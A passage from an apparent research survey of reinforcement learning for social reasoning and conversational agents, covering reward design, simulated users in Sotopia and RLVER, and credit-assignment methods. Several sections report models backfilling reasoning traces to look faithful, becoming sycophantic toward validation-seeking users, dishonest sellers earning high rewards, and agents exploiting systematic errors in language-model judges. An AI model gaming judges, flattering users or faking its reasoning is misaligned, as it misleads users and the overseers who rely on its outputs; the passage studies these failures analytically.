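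A judge compares each part with what the scenario specifies. Because the scenario records what the user believes, the belief reward has a firmer basis than a rating of how well a trace reads. In a later version of the study, the judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of belief scores. Oddly, the weights give a higher reward to a model that understands the user perfectly but offers a useless solution (0.6) than to one that solves the problem without understanding the user (0.5).

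In the first version of the study, Qwen3-8B's solution scores after ten turns rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the subject area. Its profile scores fell in three of four areas, even though the reward covered them. The later version, which uses a newer judge, reports improvements in every area on all three measures, with solution scores after ten turns rising by an average of 9.5 points. In the database example, the untrained model accepted the programmer's explanation and recommended changing the paths. The trained model described the same belief but recommended passing along the missing settings. Ruan and colleagues picked this pair afterwards from five runs because the contrast was clear, so it illustrates the intended effect but doesn't show how often it occurs.

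### Better traces or better-looking ones

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Rewarding traces that a judge rates highly might not make them more faithful. A model could settle on an option immediately and still learn to write about cues, feelings and goals in the right order. Because the structure reward penalizes visible signs of backfilling, training could remove those signs without stopping the backfilling itself.

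Wu and colleagues report that the answer options hardly appear in their 8B model's reasoning trace until the last quarter, whereas they often appear more than five times in the first quarter of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the model trained on answers alone. But the structure judge penalises early mentions, so training would make them rarer even if the model still chose its answer before reasoning.

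The best evidence for the content reward is that its reward model agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs of traces. This suggests that it can usually recognise the better of two analyses, and that rewarding its choices should make traces more accurate. But like the reward model, the experts were judging written text. They can tell whether it is true and relevant that Grimmo has never met a human, but not whether that sentence influenced the model's answer. High agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of the traces' quality than of their faithfulness. The agreement was also measured before another model had trained against the reward model and had a chance to find its errors.

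The reference analyses have a related weakness, because o3 was given the answer marked correct when it wrote them. This is harmless if that answer is right, but otherwise the analysis has to justify a wrong answer. On the question about Isabella's trip, the trained model first notes that her main interest is nature, then assumes that she wants a compromise, and finally picks the museum tour because it would also let her enjoy eco-tourism. It gives no reason why Ethan would want to go. Wu and colleagues present this trace as human-like reasoning, but it reads like a justification for an answer already chosen. The trace also mentions the options only near the end, as the structure judge requires.

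They also added irrelevant details to 40 stories that both their model and DeepSeek-R1 had handled correctly. The two models remained about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 needed much longer traces. This shows that irrelevant details lengthen the trained model's traces less than DeepSeek-R1's, but not whether altering the trained model's trace would change its answer.

Ruan and colleagues came closer to such a test. They gave three models, including an untrained Qwen3-8B, the true belief and profile of each user, and the models' solutions generally improved. When they supplied another user's belief and profile instead, all three did worse. The models evidently used these descriptions, but the researchers had put them in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model relies on the beliefs it writes down itself.

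## Simulated conversations and who scores them

The models described so far answered questions about people in stories, and their answers could not change what Sally or Grimmo did next. Training a model to act in a conversation requires a partner that responds and a judge that scores the conversation. Language models usually fill both roles, so the model in training learns another model's version of how people behave, which can differ from how they really behave.

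### How Sotopia sets up a conversation

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known environment of this kind in *SOTOPIA*. They built it to test models, but suggested its scores could also be used as training rewards.

Each conversation, or episode, combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. GPT-4 wrote most of the material, and the researchers corrected it by hand. There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each character has a profile that includes an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Characters never see each other's goals, and their relationship determines how much of each other's profile they see. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see only the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing.

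The characters take turns. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 then rates each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character reached its goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
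| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or its reputation got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |

The overall score is the average of the seven dimension scores, so a point counts the same on every dimension. A character that gains four points on its goal by lying and loses three for breaking a social rule ends up with a higher overall score.

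### A phone sale from setup to score

In one episode, Zane, a graphic designer, is selling a new Samsung phone for $650, and Giselle, an art student, wants to buy it. Giselle's private target price is $454 and Zane's is $610. Each gets a penalty for agreeing to a price much worse than their target and a bonus for getting a better one.

A person played Giselle, who pointed out that a shop would charge about the same and give a warranty. Zane offered $620 and said this was slightly above his target, revealing what he was supposed to keep private. Giselle then offered $400, arguing that there was no way to tell where the phone came from or whether someone had modified it. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened with its own target of $454, so further bargaining could only push the price above it.

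Suppose the two settle on $450. The judge restates each character's goal, discusses how far the character achieved it, and gives a whole-number score. Giselle would probably get close to 10 for goal completion and Zane a low score. Zane might also lose points under "secret" for revealing his target. Reaching an agreement would add little to the relationship score, since it is worth 0 or 1, not 5, under the guidelines for human raters. Both characters should get 0 for social rules, since neither broke one.

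No price could meet both targets, because the buyer's is $156 below the seller's. Giselle's result therefore depends largely on how easily Zane gives in.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

Zhou and colleagues formally describe Sotopia as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on its current state and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state, and "decentralized" means that several agents each act on what they see.

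In the phone sale, the state consists of the scenario, both profiles, both goals and everything the two have said and done so far. Giselle sees the scenario, Giselle's own profile and goal, the conversation, and whatever their relationship reveals about Zane, but not Zane's target or secret. An action is one of the five types of move, with free text for the details. The environment adds each action to the record of the conversation. At the end, each agent receives seven numbers as its reward.

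Adding a line to the conversation transcript is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the other agent. The partner model is part of the environment of the model being trained. Replacing the partner changes the task even if the scenario, goals and judge stay the same.

### Three sources of a score

An outside judge can read the whole conversation and both goals, and can score manners as well as results. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on a sample of episodes. When models played the characters, the correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. GPT-4 was also more lenient than people, giving its own behaviour on social rules an average score of −0.07, while they gave it −0.36. A model trained on such scores would rarely lose points for bad behaviour. The comparison was also made before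 anyone had trained a model to raise the judge's scores, and such training can make the disagreement worse.

The simulated partner can also report how it feels. This measures the model's effect on the person it is talking to, and the partner knows what that person wants. But people can be happy with a bad deal, as when a buyer believes a lie about the phone.

A program can also score a conversation by a checkable outcome, such as the agreed price. Charm doesn't affect the program's reading of the price, but a dishonest seller can still earn a high reward, as in the used-car example. Many social goals, such as comforting a friend, have no such number.

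### RLVER: the partner's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users' reported feelings to train a model in emotional support. The simulated users come from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Each has a profile with a personality, a detailed account of what is troubling them, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as getting advice that helps, being listened to or hearing that they did nothing wrong. The profile also describes which kinds of replies will raise or lower the user's mood.

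After every reply, a language model playing the user answers five questions. What is the other person trying to express? Does it fit the user's purpose and hidden intention? What is going through the user's mind? How does the user feel about the reply? By how much does the user's mood change, from −10 to 10? The environment adds this change to a mood score between 0 and 100:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

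Here e_t is the mood after turn t, Δ_t is the change, and the reward r is the final mood divided by 100. If a user starts at 50 and the changes are +6, −4, +8 and +10, the final mood is 70 and the reward is 0.70. The model then writes the user's next message to suit the new mood. If the mood reaches 100, the user says thank you and goodbye, and a very unhappy user breaks off the conversation. Otherwise the conversation ends after a fixed number of turns, which the paper gives as ten in one place and eight in another.

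Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" and "deterministic", which is misleading because a mood, unlike an answer in RLVR, has no correct value to compare it with. The profile limits what should please the user, but a language model still rates how pleasing each reply was.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the users. They compared PPO with GRPO, and also compared models that wrote a reasoning trace before each reply with models that replied directly. The table shows the users' average final mood in 100 new support scenarios and in chit-chat, which was not part of the training.

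| Training | Emotional support | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning trace | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning trace | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The best model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. The share of its support conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its score on a mathematics test fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%, and its score on a programming test rose from 26.7% to 28.0%.

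The gain is large, but DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, with the same eight kinds of hidden intention. The result shows that the model learned to please these simulated users. The study doesn't show whether the model would comfort a real person, because all its measures of empathy come from language models.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the mood score agrees with an established questionnaire on relationships in counselling. The correlation was 0.82, but Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 fill in the questionnaire instead of a patient or counsellor. DeepSeek-V3 also played the simulated user whose thoughts it used to answer. Their check with four human annotators is more convincing. The annotators read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulated user 85.3% of the time and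 with each other 78.5% of the time. The direction of the change is therefore plausible, but the annotators didn't judge its size, which also affects the reward.

### What the simulated users want

The trained model can't see the users' hidden intentions, so it has to learn a way of talking that works well across all of them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a side effect of this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They count 24.6% of RLVER's 500 users (123) as privately seeking validation. These are probably the 66 who want to hear that they are not at fault and the 57 who want praise.

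They trained the same Qwen model with different shares of validation seekers, played by a Qwen3.6 model. They then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of these posters without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation seekers in the mix.

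Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share of at-fault posters the model sided with rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group. The GRPO-trained version of RLVER's model that Wang and colleagues released shows a smaller effect in the same direction, of 3.1 or 5.6 points depending on the judge.

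The mix of simulated users therefore affects which replies are rewarded, even though it isn't in the reward formula. The problem could not have shown up in RLVER's own score, because a simulated user who wants to hear "you did nothing wrong" reports a better mood after hearing it.

### One writer or two

Before researchers trained models in such environments, many had a single model write both sides of simulated conversations. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) showed how much better this makes the results look. They ran Sotopia's scenarios with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral in three ways: one model that knew both goals wrote the whole conversation, two agents each knew only their own side, or two agents could each see the other's goal and secret.

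The single writer reached the characters' goals far more often than two agents with separate knowledge did. In one scenario, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. The single writer had Naomi yawn, and Lena immediately noticed and suggested a stop. The writer had both characters' information, so neither had to find out what the other wanted.

When the task was to find a mutual friend, letting two agents see each other's information raised their scores to about the level of a single model writing both characters. It didn't in bargaining, because each agent still pursued its own interest and sometimes walked away, while the single writer's characters always reached a deal. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of the single writer's conversations brought only limited improvement when it later had to act without seeing the other side's information.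 The training conversations contained many examples of agreement but few of someone working out what the other person wanted.

### Agents that forget which side they are on

Agents can lose their roles even when each has its own knowledge. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate car sales, hotel bookings and supply contracts. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. An agent took on its partner's identity in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. The average was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for others. Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents, typically after seven or more turns.

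Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Requiring structured responses lowered the rate to 9%. The researchers looked for lost identities only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed deal, so every failure they found counted as a success by the usual measure.

This matters for training because simulated partners often play customers. If the customer starts arguing the seller's case, the model being trained as the seller gets a high reward for an easy sale. Sotopia's judge is supposed to check for confused identities when it rates believability, but a reward based only on the goal score would not include that rating.

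### Partners who are too easy to deal with

Most simulated partners stay in role but are more patient and cooperative than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real customers in customer service tasks. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered all the relevant information, put up with the agents' mistakes and never got really frustrated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same GPT-4o agent's success rate also differed by almost nine percentage points depending on which of two Claude models played the customer.

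Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores would not correct this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulations with real purchase decisions and found that simulations of customers who lost interest fail to reproduce that loss. Suppose a seller repeats an offer five times. Many real customers would leave after the second, but the simulated one stays and eventually agrees. If the gentler conversations in the same group ended without a sale, training would reinforce the repeated offers.

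An uncooperative partner can also cause problems. In Sotopia, partners that were weak at conversation lowered everyone's scores. In one episode, Llama 2 kept ignoring GPT-4's questions about mutual friends, and both failed. Wang and colleagues also tried a harsher simulated user that gave less away and reacted well to 33.1% of support strategies, compared with 52.4% for the milder one. After training with the harsher user, the model with a reasoning trace scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 after training with the milder one. Training with the harsher user also led to a lower score when that user did the testing, 44.7 compared with 59.6. The researchers suggest that a model that rarely pleases its user gets too little feedback to improve.

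Sotopia also has limits that a different partner wouldn't remove. Only two characters talk, they can't interrupt each other, and their goals stay fixed. The episode ends with the conversation, so Giselle never finds out whether the phone works, and Zane never has to deal with a complaint.

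## Giving credit to single turns in a conversation

A conversation in Sotopia can last twenty turns, and the judge scores it only at the end. Suppose Giselle buys the phone for $450 and gets 9 out of 10 for reaching the goal. We can't tell from the 9 whether the question about a warranty, the low first offer or the thank-you at the end made the difference. Training on this score alone would reinforce all three equally. Over thousands of conversations, the useful remarks would still be reinforced more, because they occur more often in successful ones, but simulating that many conversations takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score each turn, a problem known as credit assignment.

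### Rating each remark in hindsight

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, left the decision to a judge. They had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios. When a conversation was over, GPT-4o read all of it and rated how much each remark had contributed to the speaker's goal. The researchers scaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them by the goal score:

$$r_t = G \cdot \alpha_t$$

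Here G is the goal score for the whole conversation, α_t is the rating of remark t, and r_t is the remark's reward. They call this method direct attribution and compared it with three other ways of dividing the same score. The table shows the rewards for a conversation that scored 9 and whose three remarks were rated 1, 0.5 and 0. The last column gives the average goal score after training with each method.

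| Method | Rewards | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: multiply each rating by the score | 9, 4.5, 0 | 7.21 |
| Scaled: divide the score in proportion to the ratings | 6, 3, 0 | 6.74 |
| Singular: give the whole score to the key remark | 9, 0, 0 | 6.64 |
| Uniform: give every remark the whole score | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |

(An appendix describes uniform attribution differently, with the score divided by the number of remarks. That would give 3, 3, 3.)

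These results are for Qwen2.5-7B on Sotopia's hard set, which contains 14 of the 90 scenarios. The partner was the same model before reinforcement learning, trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. That earlier model scored 6.76 itself, so only direct attribution clearly improved on it, and uniform attribution made it worse. A drawback of scaled attribution is that a remark's reward depends on how much the other remarks mattered. A remark rated 1 earns 9 if it is the only one that mattered, but 4.5 if another mattered just as much.

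Direct attribution has a weakness too, because neither the ratings nor the goal score can be negative. A remark that offends the partner earns 0 at worst, the same as harmless small talk. The instructions also tell GPT-4o to rate how critical a remark was and ignore its quality. If GPT-4o follows this literally, it could give a high rating to a blunder that made the negotiation fail.

During training, the model writes new remarks, and there is no finished conversation in which to judge them. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict a remark's reward from the dialogue up to that point. The policy receives part of a conversation and writes 16 possible next remarks. The reward model scores them, and GRPO reinforces those that score above average. The conversation doesn't continue from any of these remarks, so the policy learns about their consequences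 only through the reward model.

The full method also rates how much each remark contributes to the relationship and to learning something new. It uses the smallest and largest reward to rescale the three rewards to between 0 and 1, then averages them. It is unclear whether the smallest and largest come from one conversation or from the whole dataset. If they come from one conversation, the goal score would cancel out, so ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 would become rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 whether the conversation had scored 9 or 2.

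With all three rewards, the goal score rose from 7.21 to 7.81. The trained model scored 7.17 with GPT-4o as its partner, slightly above the 6.97 that GPT-4o scored in the same role.

To test whether hindsight matters, Yu and colleagues had a judge rate the remarks again from only the dialogue so far, and trained a second reward model and policy on these ratings. With the imitation-trained model again as partner, that policy scored 6.69, compared with 7.81 for the one trained on ratings made with hindsight. Reinforcement learning without hindsight had brought no improvement. Both reward models are given only the dialogue so far, so the difference must come from the ratings they were trained on. Ratings made with hindsight reflect the partner's actual reaction, so a reward model trained on many of them can learn which kinds of remark tend to be well received.

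The smaller differences are less reliable. Doubling the weight of any one of the three rewards lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth reward for believability lowered it to 6.30. I see no obvious reason why modest changes in the weights should lower the score so much. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain these drops, as well as the 0.47-point gap between direct and scaled attribution.

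### Computing what each remark adds

A rating of importance is a judge's opinion. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a remark's contribution by simulating conversations with and without it. It divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the gains from a joint effort.

Suppose Giselle makes two remarks, a question about the warranty and an offer of $450 in cash. With neither remark, conversations like this one end with an average score of 5. With only the question, the average is 6, with only the offer it is 7, and with both it is 9. The value of the offer depends on what is already there. Added to nothing, it is worth 2 points, but after the question it is worth 3. The Shapley value averages over both orders:

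| Order | Question adds | Offer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question first | 1 | 3 |
| Offer first | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The two averages add up to 4, which is exactly the difference between having both remarks and having neither. For n remarks, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all remarks, S is any subset without remark i, and v(S) is the value of a conversation that contains only the remarks in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the remarks in S come before i. A remark that never changes anything gets 0, and one that does harm gets a negative value.

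To find v(S), SAVOIR deletes the remarks outside S, along with the partner's replies to them. Two models then continue the shortened conversation to its end twice, and v(S) is the average score of the two runs. Half of each score depends on the goal, 30% on the relationship and 20% on new knowledge. A remark therefore gets credit for what it makes possible later, even if that didn't happen in the original conversation.

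Sixteen remarks have 65,536 subsets, which would take too long to try. SAVOIR samples at most 200 of them and estimates the Shapley values by regression, which assigns each remark a number so that the numbers in each subset add up to roughly that subset's value. Subsets with very few or almost all of the remarks get the most weight because they best show what a single remark adds. By the researchers' formula, a conversation with 16 remarks requires 194 subsets and 388 simulated continuations, although their example gives only about half as many.

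In one example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game, and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia says how much winning matters, promises help in return, offers to finish in five minutes and then write an outline, and says, "Great, let's get started then." The conversation is worth 5 points without these four remarks and 8 with them. The remarks have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the 3 points gained.

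SAVOIR then rescales the values to run from 0 to 10, giving 0.8, 4.2, 10 and 0. This discards much of what makes the Shapley value attractive. The closing remark helped a little but now scores 0. The best remark in every conversation scores 10, even if the conversation went badly and that remark was only the least bad. The values also depend on some odd conversations, such as one where only Mia's closing remark is left and she agrees to start something that nobody has proposed.

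The rest of the training follows Yu and colleagues, with a reward model that learns to predict the values and GRPO on single turns. On the hard set with GPT-4o as partner, the trained model scored 7.18, compared with 6.68 for a version of Sotopia-RL that Feng and colleagues retrained using the original code. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for their own model, which would reduce the advantage from 0.50 points to 0.01. The retrained version is arguably the fairer comparison, because both models had the same computing resources. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partner, the gap was only 0.10 points (6.64 against 6.54).

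Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. The simulated continuations alone raised the score from 6.68 to 6.89, and the Shapley value alone raised it to 6.96. According to the paper, the Shapley-only version uses the final outcome of the original conversation as the value of every subset. If so, no remark would change the value and every Shapley value would be 0, so the researchers must have computed something else.

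Five experts compared how the two reward models distributed credit in the 14 hard scenarios. They found SAVOIR's distribution fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. This is better evidence for the method than its goal score, because the experts judged the credit directly.

### Training on whole conversations

Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR both improve one remark at a time. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the policy play whole conversations of 10 to 20 turns and trains it with PPO.

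After each of the policy's remarks, PPO's second network estimates how much reward is still to come. The basic signal for turn t is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where R_t is the reward for the turn, V(s_t) and V(s_{t+1}) are the estimates before and after it, and γ is 0.95, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network expects 1.5 points before a remark that earns 0.24. If the partner reacts well and the estimate rises to 1.8, the signal is 0.24 + 0.95 × 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.45. If the partner takes offence and the estimate falls to 1.0, the same remark gets −0.31. The advantage of a turn is the sum of its own signal and those of all later turns, each weighted about 10% less than the one before. News of a success ten turns later thus still reaches the opening remark, at about 36% of its strength.

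The reward for each turn comes from a language model that scores six things:

- whether the remark advances the speaker's goal,
- whether its tactics suit the situation,
- how well it handles the partner's feelings,
- whether it fits the speaker's character,
- whether it follows from the conversation, and
- whether it is a good turn in itself, for instance concise and not stalling.

For each of these, the scoring model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for that moment and checks the remark against them. The score is the share of criteria the remark meets. The model also decides how much each score counts. Coherence, character and rapport count most early in a conversation, and the goal and tactics count most in the middle. Towards the end, the weights balance a good conclusion with the relationship. The reward for the turn is the weighted average of the scores, multiplied by 0.3. The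 last turn also receives the reward for the outcome.

This formula risks rewarding longer conversations. Each extra turn can add up to 0.3 points, while delaying a success worth 1 point by one turn loses only 0.05 points. The criterion against stalling may be enough to prevent this, but it is only a small part of the reward.

The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of scenarios with four different partners. The share of goals reached rose by 9.2 percentage points on average, with the 0-to-10 scores on two of the sets converted to percentages. Much of this gain came from the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, which improved by 17.6 points, while the other three improved by 6.4 on average. But on the hard set with GPT-5.5 as partner, goal scores fell from 7.05 to 6.22 for Gemma-3-4B and from 6.58 to 5.94 for Qwen3-8B.

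The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The table shows the percentage of goals reached with GPT-5.5 as partner on the 259 test scenarios of Sotopia-π, a larger collection in the style of Sotopia.

| Training | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 53.2 |
| All rewards, with GRPO instead of PPO | 53.4 |
| Without the score for advancing the goal | 55.3 |
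| Equal weights throughout | 58.7 |
| Best fixed weights | 60.9 |
| Full method | 63.3 |

The model hardly improved when it learned only from the outcome, even though PPO is designed to pass such a reward back to earlier turns. Almost all of the gain came from the scores for single turns. Leaving out the score for the partner's feelings lowered the goal score by only 1.5 points, but it reduced the improvement in the relationship from 0.516 to 0.401 on a scale from −1 to 1.

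The trained and untrained models respond differently in a scenario where Ethan wants Benjamin to play faster in a board game without hurting Benjamin's feelings. The untrained model, playing Ethan, replies, "Sure, take your time," and Benjamin eventually proposes a one-minute limit unprompted. The judge gives Ethan 0 because he never raised the issue. In the trained model's conversation, Benjamin, played by GPT-5.5, opens by asking the others to call a timer if the delays continue. The trained model later suggests a timer, and the two agree on ninety seconds. The untrained model didn't get this opportunity in the same form.

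Wang and colleagues name three remaining failures but don't say how often they occur. The trained models compromise too much, react rigidly to unexpected moves and lose track of earlier events in very long conversations. As an example of compromising too much, Zane sells the phone far below the target price just to keep Giselle happy. As a remedy, they suggest a floor below which the agent may not go.

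### The case against GRPO in long conversations

The ten-point gap between PPO and GRPO in the table fits the researchers' mathematical argument. PPO's reward estimate depends on how the conversation has gone so far. When GRPO compares whole conversations, its estimate depends only on the group's average reward per turn and the number of turns left.

At turn 8, one conversation may be close to a deal, with another 1.8 points expected, while in another the partner is angry and only 0.4 points are expected. The group's average is 1.1. In the angry conversation, the policy apologises well, and the conversation then earns 0.7. The apology's advantage is +0.3 compared with the 0.4 expected there, but −0.4 compared with the group average, so GRPO discourages it. A careless remark that reduces the friendly conversation from 1.8 to 1.5 gets +0.4 because the result is still above the group average.

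These errors cancel out on average, because good and bad remarks in an angry conversation are all marked down by the same amount. But each update becomes noisier. The researchers approximate the additional variance, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as

$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert U_m\rVert^2\,\bigl(V(s_{m-1}) - \mu_0 D_m\bigr)^2\right]$$

where M is the number of turns, U_m is the direction in which turn m pushes the model's weights, V(s_{m−1}) is the reward to expect before that turn, μ₀ is the average reward per turn, and D_m is the number of turns left, with later ones counting less. The extra noise is zero only if all conversations at the same turn have the same prospects.

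The argument depends on PPO's network predicting the future reward correctly. If it doesn't, its errors add the same kind of noise, and GRPO can be the better choice. The argument also doesn't apply to Sotopia-RL's use of GRPO, where all 16 remarks in a group respond to the same moment in the same conversation and so start with the same prospects. In the researchers' own test with GPT-5.5, a retrained Sotopia-RL reached 60.5% of its goals, compared with 63.3% for SocialRL and 53.4% for GRPO on whole conversations.

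### Segments, progress and strategies

A 2025 method by Aobo Kong and others, segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO), assigns credit to stretches of several turns. It trains the model on pairs of segments, making the better segment more probable relative to the worse one. Comparing segments keeps each remark in the context of its exchange, but the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't try out new behaviour during training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with SDPO for their comparison, the share of goals it reached on Sotopia-π, averaged over four partners, rose from 42.3% to 43.9%. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations reached 47.4%.

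Another approach is to ask a judge before and after each remark how close the speaker is to the goal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, reward each remark for the change in score, relative to how far the score could have risen or fallen. A remark that raises the score from 6 to 8 earns 0.75 because it covers half of the remaining distance to 10. A remark that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5, and one that lowers it from 6 to 3 earns 0.25. Near the ends of the scale, a small error by the judge can change the reward a lot, since a rise from 9 to 10 earns the full 1 point.

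Their algorithm, AMPO, also teaches the model how long to think before replying. The model chooses among four levels, from an immediate reply to simulating the effects of several strategies. AMPO adds a second advantage to the one in GRPO. This second advantage compares each level's average reward with that of the others, or favours the level with shorter outputs if all outputs get the same reward. The trained model used the deepest level in 53% of the first four turns and mostly replied immediately near the end, when the important decisions had been made. It scored 7.50 on the hard set with GPT-4o as partner and wrote an average of 647 tokens per turn, compared with 905 after ordinary GRPO with the same four levels.

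In AMPO's self-play tests, a model trained only to reply immediately scored 7.08 on the hard set, while one trained always to use the deepest level of reasoning scored 7.62. This complicates the view of Feng and colleagues, who concluded from the low scores of reasoning models such as o3-mini that social skill takes intuition and that long deliberation may get in its way.

In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) reward the model's strategy for a turn separately from its reply. The model writes the strategy first, then a reply that carries it out. A judge scores the strategy on how much progress it is likely to bring and whether it is complete. The strategy also gets credit for the progress made by a reply based on it.

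The sampled replies are rewarded for progress towards the goal if their goal scores vary widely, and for following the strategy if the scores are almost the same. This solves a problem with GRPO, which can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. If a judge gives four equally good replies 6, 6, 6 and 7, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only right answer among four.

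This method scored 7.65 on the hard set with GPT-4o as partner. Training only the strategies gave 7.45, and training only the replies gave 7.20. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 5.91 with the same two-step format, and fine-tuning on expert examples raised its score to 7.11. AMPO improved similarly, from 5.90 before training to 7.15 after imitation and 7.50 after reinforcement learning.

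### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table shows how much the goal score of one method, Sotopia-RL, varies on the same 14 scenarios, so the scores 7.17, 7.18, 7.50 and 7.65 don't necessarily show steady progress.

| Reported by | Partner | Judge | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Imitation-trained model | GPT-4 | 8.25 |
| Yu and colleagues | Imitation-trained model | GPT-4o | 7.81 |
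| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.39 |
| Yu and colleagues | Imitation-trained model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.35 |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.17 |
| Feng and colleagues, retrained | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.68 |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 6.38 |
| Wang and colleagues, retrained | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.34 |

Changing the partner or judge shifts the score by more than most of the differences between methods. Even with the same partner and judge, Yu and colleagues report scores of both 7.17 and 7.39, a larger gap than that between AMPO and the method that rewards strategies separately.

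Some published comparisons mix scores measured with different partners. Feng and colleagues list Sotopia-RL's self-play score as 7.81, next to SAVOIR's 7.93, but 7.81 matches the score Yu and colleagues measured for Sotopia-RL with the weaker, imitation-trained partner. The table that shows SAVOIR's 7.18 as the best result with GPT-4o as partner also omits AMPO's higher score of 7.50, although the paper discusses AMPO elsewhere.

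## How trained agents exploit language model judges

In Sotopia-RL, SAVOIR and similar methods, a language model produces both the goal scores and the training rewards. A higher score may mean that an agent has become better at reaching its goals, or only that it writes conversations that a language model rates more highly. To find out which, two groups also had people rate the conversations of agents trained in Sotopia. One group found that training had widened the gap between the language model's ratings and people's, while the other reported no reward hacking.

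### Why the score and the quality come apart

Suppose a judge's score for a remark is the remark's real quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. If training picks the highest-scoring of sixteen remarks, that remark will score about 2.5 points above average. Only half of this comes from better quality, and the rest is error, because picking the highest score also favours remarks that the judge overrates.

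Random errors in a judge's scores slow training, but they don't consistently favour any kind of remark, so an agent can't learn to exploit them. Systematic errors are worse. If a judge gives extra credit for reassuring phrases, every update makes those phrases a little more likely. The agent can keep adding them long after it has run out of ways to negotiate a better price, and from then on its score rises while the quality of its negotiation stays flat or falls.

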